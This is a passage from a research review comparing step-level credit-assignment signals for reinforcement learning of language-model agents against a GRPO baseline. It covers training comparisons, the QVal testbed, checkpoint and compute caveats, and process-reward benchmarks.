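| RLSD | Reweights tokens | 46.54 | 6 / 6 / 0 | −70.0 | 1.21 |
| SDAR | Extra loss | 46.33 | 3 / 8 / 1 | −18.3 | 1.18 |
| OVCSD | Continues failed attempts | 46.17 | 5 / 7 / 0 | −69.7 | 1.37 |
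| ICSD | Extra loss | 44.75 | 7 / 4 / 1 | −66.0 | 1.29 |
| ADRS | Changes rewards and advantages | 44.61 | 3 / 8 / 1 | −23.4 | 1.10 |
| GRPO+OPSD | Extra loss | 43.05 | 6 / 5 / 1 | −80.5 | 1.16 |
| Skill-SD | Extra loss | 39.45 | 5 / 6 / 1 | −70.0 | 1.15 |

Only PCSD and AgentOPSD have a higher average than GRPO. Every method beat GRPO in at least one setting, so a paper that tested any of them in only a few settings could have reported a success. Counting wins is also misleading. ICSD won seven settings, the most of any method, but its average is almost five points below GRPO's because its 4B WebShop agent ended with a success rate of zero.

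The next table gives the results for each setting. The ScienceWorld figures are task scores and the others are percentages.

| Environment | Model | GRPO | PCSD | AgentOPSD | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2B | 28.5 | 72.3 | 47.5 | Skill-SD, 74.3 |
| ALFWorld | 4B | 82.1 | 79.8 | 75.0 | RLSD, 84.4 |
| ALFWorld | 9B | 62.7 | 72.8 | 78.0 | ICSD, 89.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 2B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | OVCSD, 13.9 |
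| ScienceWorld | 4B | 32.2 | 23.9 | 32.8 | OCSD, 41.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 9B | 59.0 | 58.6 | 42.5 | GRPO, 59.0 |
| Search questions | 2B | 32.4 | 33.2 | 34.5 | ICSD, 39.4 |
| Search questions | 4B | 45.2 | 43.1 | 44.3 | ICSD, 45.9 |
| Search questions | 9B | 46.6 | 45.4 | 45.8 | OCSD, 48.2 |
| WebShop | 2B | 70.8 | 74.7 | 70.5 | GRPO+OPSD, 77.1 |
| WebShop | 4B | 66.0 | 72.2 | 72.1 | GRPO+OPSD, 77.2 |
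| WebShop | 9B | 70.0 | 74.3 | 72.3 | GRPO+OPSD, 74.9 |

No method did best in every setting. PCSD has the highest average but isn't the best in any one setting, while Skill-SD has the lowest average and the best result on ALFWorld with the 2B model. The same method can also help a small model and harm a larger one. On ScienceWorld, OCSD scored 13 points higher than GRPO with the 2B model and 10 points higher with the 4B model, but 15 points lower with the 9B model.

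PCSD's 44-point gain on ALFWorld with the 2B model accounts for 80% of its total advantage over GRPO. Without that setting, its average lead over GRPO falls from 4.6 points to 1.0, and AgentOPSD's falls from 1.7 to 0.1.

GRPO's ALFWorld results are another reason for caution. The 9B agent scored 19 points lower than the 4B agent, although a larger model normally does at least as well. All ten alternatives beat GRPO at 9B, but only two did at 4B. One unlucky GRPO run could produce this pattern, because every method in a setting is compared with the same baseline run.

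On WebShop, GRPO+OPSD did best at all three sizes, with gains of 5 to 11 points, but these gains cannot come from information about which steps were good. The method's extra loss raises the probability of every token the agent wrote with the same weight, whatever the teacher's score for that token. On a fresh batch of attempts, these increases should roughly cancel out on average, because the agent already writes each token in proportion to its probability. The gains may be due to chance or to a side effect, such as making the agent more certain of its choices.

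PCSD also adds an extra loss, and its WebShop gains of 4 to 6 points were smaller than those of GRPO+OPSD at every size, so these gains are weak evidence that its teacher's scores helped. To show that the scores matter, a paper has to compare its method with both plain GRPO and the same loss under constant weights.

### Collapse, recovery and the choice of checkpoint

The researchers also tested every agent every five steps during training. On ALFWorld, the 4B agent trained with AgentOPSD reached 60.0% at step 35, scored 4.3% or less in all six tests from step 45 to step 70, and recovered to 79.3% by step 100. The final score alone does not show this collapse, and a developer who stopped training at step 60 would have had an agent that almost always failed. With GRPO+OPSD, the agent reached 39.3% at step 20, fell to zero by step 25 and never recovered.

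In nine of the 132 runs, the agent's final score was at least 20 points below its best. In such cases, the choice of checkpoint can change which method scores higher, as in these ALFWorld results.

| Run | Best checkpoint (%) | Step 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4B | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| OCSD, 4B | 85.0 | 51.4 |
| GRPO, 2B | 31.4 | 27.1 |
| RLSD, 2B | 75.0 | 46.4 |

The choice of checkpoint can change which method wins. At 4B, OCSD narrowly beats GRPO when their best checkpoints are compared but loses by 32 points when their last checkpoints are. RLSD's 2B agent lost nearly 29 points in the last five training steps.

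The way an agent picks its tokens during a test can also determine whether a paper reports a collapse or a small success. A 2B search agent trained with OVCSD answered 38.0% of questions correctly at training step 70 when it always picked the most likely next token, but only 1.3% at step 100. When the final agent sampled its tokens with some randomness instead, it scored 33.2%, slightly better than GRPO.

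Standard numerical checks would have missed most of the failures. Sixteen runs scored below 5 on their last test during training, but only three of them produced invalid gradient values (the numbers that determine each update). Five of the 16 were WebShop agents that ended up using nearly all of their 15 allowed actions without completing a purchase correctly. Nine were 2B ScienceWorld agents, including GRPO's, that never learned much.

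### What the gains cost

Methods trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute and time. The teacher has to rescore the agent's tokens, and some methods also run extra attempts. A failing agent often uses all its allowed turns, which makes each step slower. In 112 of the 120 comparisons with GRPO, the alternative took longer to train. Of those 112, it scored higher in 47, lower in 58 and the same in seven.

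To account for time, the researchers used the latest score each method had reached when GRPO finished. The table shows averages over the three model sizes.

| Environment and method | Step 100 (%) | Within GRPO's training time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| ALFWorld, AgentOPSD | 68.1 | 37.6 |
| ALFWorld, RLSD | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| WebShop, GRPO | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| WebShop, PCSD | 73.2 | 63.8 |

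AgentOPSD leads GRPO by 10 points on ALFWorld at step 100 but trails by 20 when both get equal training time. Most of this reversal probably comes from the 4B run that collapsed and recovered. In that setting, GRPO needed 14.9 hours and AgentOPSD needed 22.6, so the equal-time comparison measures AgentOPSD about two-thirds of the way through its training, when its agent was probably still scoring close to zero. PCSD's reversal on WebShop involved no comparable collapse, and extra training time is a more likely cause.

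A time limit does not always favour GRPO. RLSD's lead on ALFWorld grew, because its earlier checkpoints were better than its last ones.

Zhang raises the related question of whether a fixed amount of computation is better spent on more attempts with crude credit or fewer attempts with finer credit. No paper has answered this systematically, and these results don't settle it because GRPO did not get extra attempts to make up for the other methods' longer training.

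### PCSD's gain in its own paper and here

The next table compares PCSD's gains over GRPO in its own paper with those in the common comparison, in points.

| Environment | Own paper, 1.7B | Own paper, 3B | Comparison, 2B | Comparison, 4B | Comparison, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +13.3 | +15.6 | +43.8 | −2.2 | +10.1 |
| WebShop | +20.3 | +3.9 | +3.9 | +6.2 | +4.3 |
| ScienceWorld | not tested | not tested | 0 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
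| Search questions | not tested | not tested | +0.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

In the comparison, PCSD's average gain on ALFWorld was 17 points, about as large as in its own paper, but the gain varied widely between models. The gain on WebShop was smaller and more consistent. PCSD did not improve the average on either environment that its paper left out. A developer could reasonably try it on tasks like those in ALFWorld, but has little reason to expect it to help elsewhere.

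The two sets of results also differ in the models and the length of training. PCSD trained its own agents for 150 steps, so some of them may not have reached their best performance.

### One training run per setting

The researchers apparently ran each of the 11 methods only once in each of the 12 settings, since there were 132 runs in total. The eight seeds changed only the tests of the finished agents, so the standard deviations of one or two points given for most scores leave out the variation between training runs. They acknowledge this and treat win counts and score differences as descriptive.

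Variation between training runs may be much larger. When Wang and colleagues changed how quickly AgentOPSD discounts older evidence, its 7B agent scored 87.5%, 89.1%, 82.0% and 85.2% on ALFWorld, with no clear trend. They conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to this setting. If so, much of the 7.1-point range is probably noise. The range is almost as large as AgentOPSD's 7.9-point lead over GRPO in the same paper. The main results use the setting that gave 89.1%, the highest of the four scores.

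Training settings may also have put some methods at a disadvantage, so a low score may reflect poor tuning as well as a weak method. The researchers took most settings from the original papers and code, where teams had chosen them for other models, and kept each method's own settings the same at all three sizes. Some methods also ran on tasks for which their designers had not published settings. RLSD was originally designed for reasoning problems, and the researchers used another team's adaptation of it for agents.

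All the models had 9B parameters or fewer and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the ranking may not hold for larger agents that reason at length. The overall average combines success rates with ScienceWorld's task scores, which can be negative, so a difference of a point or two in that average has no clear practical meaning.

The strongest finding is that no method reliably beat GRPO, because it doesn't depend on the exact ranking of the methods, which is much less certain. More training runs would make the ranking more certain, but the average run took 92 GPU-hours, and three runs for every combination would have taken about 36,000 GPU-hours.

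## Can a step signal be tested before any training?

The comparison of eleven training methods used 12,124 GPU-hours, even with only one run per setting. QVal, a testbed by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, requires no training. It measures whether a signal ranks an agent's possible actions correctly, a property the researchers call Q-alignment. Its datasets still use the project's earlier name, *SignalBench*.

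### How the test works

QVal has four steps:

1. Researchers take states from recorded attempts and list several actions the agent could choose in each.
2. They estimate the Q-value of each action under a strong reference policy, which continues the task after that action.
3. The method under test scores the same actions.
4. They compare the order of the scores with the order of the Q-values.

The *SignalBench* collection has 100 examples from ALFWorld, 100 from TerminalBench (command-line tasks), 239 from the grid game FrozenLake and 94 from OpenApps (simulated computer apps). The ALFWorld examples have 377 candidate actions, or nearly four per state.

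A common measure of agreement between two orderings of n items is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for a random order. With four actions, it simplifies to 1 minus a tenth of the sum. The table uses the moment in the vase attempt when the agent is at shelf 5, which is empty. The Q-value for shelf 6 comes from the dataset, and the other numbers are invented.

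| Action | Q-value (rank) | Signal A (rank) | Signal B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to shelf 6 | 0.81 (1) | 70 (2) | 0.9 (1) |
| Go to shelf 7 | 0.77 (2) | 75 (1) | 0.3 (4) |
| Examine shelf 5 | 0.74 (3) | 20 (4) | 0.6 (2) |
| Go to the armchair | 0.70 (4) | 30 (3) | 0.5 (3) |

Signal A is off by one rank in every row, so the sum of squared differences is 4 and ρ is 0.6. Signal B's differences are 0, 2, 1 and 1, so the sum of their squares is 6 and ρ is 0.4. Signal A has the higher correlation, but an agent that always takes the top-ranked action does better with signal B. A developer who wants a signal for choosing actions should also check how often its top-ranked action is the best one.

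Four actions have only 24 possible orders, so one state is weak evidence. Over 100 independent states, a signal that ranked four actions at random would usually have an average rank correlation within about 0.11 of zero. The ALFWorld states appear to come from 39 attempts, and states from the same attempt share a task, so the actual margin is wider. Small differences between two methods in one environment are therefore not good evidence that one is better.

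### Simple prompts did best

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods from seven families with six open-weight models in the four environments. They ran more than 1,200 evaluations of these 504 combinations, so they must have tested many combinations in more than one form. Simple prompts ranked actions better than recent methods from the literature, and methods from the same family got similar results. Both findings held across model sizes, environments and types of observation.

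This breadth makes it unlikely that one unusual model or environment explains the result. But the test suits prompted judges, because a developer can ask a judge how likely the agent is to succeed after a given action, which is almost exactly what a Q-value measures. Many other signals are meant for something different, such as adjusting an outcome reward during training, and QVal doesn't test that use.

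If variants of one idea perform alike, a developer can try one low-compute method from each family before working on refinements.

### Labels from a slow searcher

The policy that continues the task limits how accurate a ranking by Q-value can be. In ALFWorld, that policy is a script, and *SignalBench* keeps the best return from its runs. The script seems to search poorly in at least one case. The agent that had to put a watch in a safe earned a discounted return of 0.463, which fits about 15 turns at a discount of 0.95. The label for a state near the start of the same attempt is 0.150, which fits about 37 turns, so even the script's best run apparently took more than twice as long as the agent whose actions it helps to grade.

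Labels for a search can then reflect the order in which the script happens to check locations, so an action that brings the agent closer to the script's next stop may outrank a more sensible guess.

A single wrong label can also distort the correlation when each state has so few actions. Suppose a mistake like the Q-value of 0 for looking at a closed drawer moves the second-best of four actions to last place. A signal that ranked all four correctly would then get a correlation of only 0.4.

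Even perfectly accurate step labels may mislead an agent if they are based on a different agent's chances of success. Suppose a software agent can either rewrite a faulty module or add a small patch. A strong agent might succeed 95% of the time after starting the rewrite and 90% after the patch, while a weak agent might succeed 20% and 60% of the time, respectively. A signal that agrees with the strong agent would steer the weak one towards the rewrite, where it usually fails. Strong provers caused a related problem in Setlur and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

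### Does a better ordering produce a better agent?

No one appears to have measured the Q-alignment of several signals and correlated it with the gains of language-model agents trained on them. The eleven-method comparison could supply the training results for such a study, since it includes ten alternatives to GRPO. A researcher would still have to measure how well each method's scores rank actions. With only ten methods, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the noise from single training runs would make any real relationship harder to detect.

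The closest evidence for agents comes from self-distillation. Zou and colleagues' error contrast measures whether the teacher penalizes the steps that contain errors. It predicted performance after training much better in some settings than in others.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in mathematics. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, they trained small language models with a Monte Carlo reward. They cut each solution into six segments and credited each segment with how much it changed the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Before training, they compared the update this reward would make to the model's weights with an estimate of the update that would most increase accuracy. They compared only the part of the update that could not come from reweighting whole solutions, which is what GRPO does.

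The Monte Carlo reward passed easily, with an average cosine of 0.84 between the two directions. The average was −0.01 for an implicit reward similar to PRIME's, and also for the Monte Carlo reward when its scores were shuffled within each solution.

Training did not confirm this. After equal numbers of updates, adding the Monte Carlo reward with a low weight gave about the same accuracy as GRPO alone, while adding it with a high weight gave accuracy 12.4 points lower. The high-weight model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, yet the cosine never dropped below 0.969, meaning that the reward's direction should still have helped at every checkpoint. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimised the reward, because it had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as the low-weight models. With a different training recipe, the reward did beat GRPO by 1.5 points after equal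 numbers of updates.

They also tried a measure called efficiency, which accounts for the noise in the updates and the number of tokens each update needs. They used it to predict the accuracy that each version of the reward would reach with a fixed token budget. GRPO reached about 41%.

| Continuations from each cut | Efficiency per token (GRPO = 1) | Predicted accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) |
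|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 35.9 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 27.5 | 26.3 |

The predictions had the right order but were all too high. The test also overestimated two versions of a learned value model, which needs no continuations. It predicted average leads over GRPO of 2.0 and 0.9 points, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. A test like this can reject a wasteful signal but can't confirm a gain of a point or two. Papers on agents often report larger gains, so errors of this size might matter less there, but nobody knows how large the errors would be.

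QVal would give the same mark to two signals that rank actions equally well, even if one took ten times as much computation, but that difference can matter in training. With four continuations from each cut, continuations took up 91% of the tokens used with the Monte Carlo reward. GRPO could make 584 updates with the tokens that the Monte Carlo reward needed for 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time instead, its lead was 7.8 points. For short mathematical solutions, this partly answers Zhang's question of whether to spend computation on more attempts or on finer credit.

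Evidence from robotics is mixed. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) trained a model to predict how far a robot had got with a task. The model ranked the states in demonstrations almost perfectly, but adding it to imitation learning did not significantly improve success. The direction in which predicted progress rose fastest was only weakly aligned with the expert's next action (average cosine 0.22). When the model was also trained to match the expert's actions, the cosine rose to 0.95. The original model's ranking of states therefore did not translate into a good choice of action, a failure that QVal partly guards against by comparing actions within one state.

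In *Robo-ValueRL* (2026), by contrast, the version of a value model that scored best on reliability tests also produced the most successful robot, both at inserting chips and at taking blocks apart. The tests measured whether predicted values rose steadily with progress, changed smoothly and dropped after mistakes. They covered more than order, which may be why they were more informative. But the versions were all variants of one method with a shared training setup, which makes them easier to compare than 21 methods from seven families.

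Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that QVal is better than judging signals by training agents, because training is expensive, its results mix the quality of a signal with engineering choices, and different families need such different setups that their results are hard to compare. The conflicting results from training comparisons support this complaint. They offer QVal as a way to improve signals before any training run, which is a reasonable use for it. A developer still has to train at least a few agents, because a signal that ranks actions well could fail for any of the reasons above.

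### One number for many tokens

QVal needs one score per action, but some methods score each token. In the self-distillation example, the teacher's scores for the wasted command "go to shelf 3" added up to −2.12, almost entirely because of the "3". Suppose the agent also wrote 40 tokens of reasoning before the command and the teacher gave each of them +0.06. The turn's total would then be +0.28, making the wasted action look good. A training loss that treats tokens separately would still make the "3" less likely.

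Some methods depend on this separation. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) first checks whether a hint at a given turn improves what follows, then concentrates training on the tokens in that turn where teacher and student confidently prefer different words. Summing or averaging the token scores would discard this selection. A low Q-alignment can therefore come from the rule that combines the token scores, and Oh and colleagues' 25 combinations for progress advantage show how widely that choice can vary.

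The objection matters little to a developer who wants to choose between whole actions, since that requires one number per action anyway. It matters more for a method such as SDPO, which also trains on words the agent could have written but didn't.

### Benchmarks that look for errors

An older kind of test measures whether a scorer can find mistakes. ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, has about 3,400 cases in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. Similar tests for agents need a different definition of a mistake, because an agent that does a task well often looks in the wrong place along the way.

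*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels a step +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Two people labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them, but a separate group without these suggestions agreed with 84.1% of the final labels in a sample of 100 attempts.

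*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the scorer two possible tool calls, one correct and one plausible but wrong. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebRewardBench, which pairs one preferred action on a web page with four rejected ones. The table gives the best results in these papers. Newer models would probably do better.

| Benchmark | Size | Best result | Simple baseline |
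|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts | 81.6% of steps, 65.8% of first errors (Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning) | About 63% of steps, by always answering +1 |
| ToolPRMBench | 984 pairs | 78.6% (a 4B model trained for the task) | 50%, by guessing |
| WebRewardBench | 69 cases from WebArena, 707 from Mind2Web | 85.0% of WebArena tasks with every step right (Web-Shepherd, 8B) | 20% of steps, by guessing |

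The 63% baseline is an estimate from the label shares that Fan and colleagues report. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 54.4% of steps correctly and Qwen3-8B 57.1%, so both did worse than a program that approves every step. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a 30B Qwen3 model had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often called correct. Finding the first error was harder than labelling steps in general, but it is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

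On ToolPRMBench's tasks from BFCL, a test of multi-turn tool calls, GPT-5 chose the correct call 44.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 45.9%, both worse than guessing. This is puzzling because Li and colleagues had used these two models, along with a third, to check that the calls labeled correct were better. The models may answer differently when they compare two calls than when they check a proposed label, or many BFCL labels may have been disputed. The best scorer reached 86.4% on these tasks after training on others from the same source, so it may have learned patterns in the labels as well as the rules of the tools.

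WebRewardBench's headline figure of 85.0% on WebArena seems to mean 17 of only 20 tasks, since all the WebArena percentages are multiples of five. On the larger Mind2Web part, the same model got every step right in 51% to 61% of tasks. GPT-4o ranked the preferred WebArena actions lower when it was given screenshots as well as text, even with a checklist of subgoals.

More recent benchmarks extend the idea. CUAStepBench, used in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), labels every step of computer-use attempts across 177 applications. WebPRMBench keeps the format of one preferred action and four rejected ones. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) found that a scorer ranked actions better on WebPRMBench when it also received a prediction of the page each action would lead to.

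There is some evidence that these tests predict how well a scorer chooses among candidates. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench brought larger gains when they chose among eight options, and models below 50% often made the agent worse. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning choose among eight attempts at research questions. Its accuracy was 56.6% when it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% when it used step labels to choose among the attempts it judged successful. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the gain would be four questions. Neither group trained an agent on the scores.

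### When an error label and a Q-value disagree

An error label describes only the step itself, while a Q-value describes the agent's chance of success after that step. The two often agree because mistakes tend to lower that chance, but they can disagree in several ways.

| Situation | Error label | Ranking by Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct routes, one much shorter | Both +1 | The shorter route wins if delay has a cost |
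| A mistyped search that the agent can repeat on the next turn | −1 | Only slightly below the best action |
| A sensible look in an empty drawer | 0 | Low if the labels reflect where the object really is |
| Several ways to continue after an unnoticed error | All −1 if they depend on it | The one most likely to expose the error wins |

The last case matters most for an agent that has made an error and needs help choosing its next action. A scorer that reproduces Fan and colleagues' labels perfectly gives the agent no guidance until one of the available actions would correct the error. But the same labeling rule suits choosing among finished attempts. When Fan and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to judge every step independently instead, its accuracy at choosing attempts fell from 64.2% to 50.9%.

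Benchmarks with one preferred action can also mark a scorer wrong for accepting a good alternative. *GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates the same problem in tests of agents with an example. One agent takes the demonstrated action 20% of the time and another valid action 70% of the time, so it succeeds 90% of the time. A second agent takes the demonstrated action 40% of the time and the other valid action 10% of the time, so it succeeds only 50% of the time. A test that accepts only the demonstrated action gives the second agent twice the score of the first. Kim and colleagues use rules to filter out rejected actions that are valid, and QVal avoids the problem by giving equally good actions equal Q-values, apart from noise.

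An agent can have a high share of its steps labeled correct because it gives up. Of the five agents whose attempts Fan and colleagues collected, Qwen3-4B solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more mistakes.
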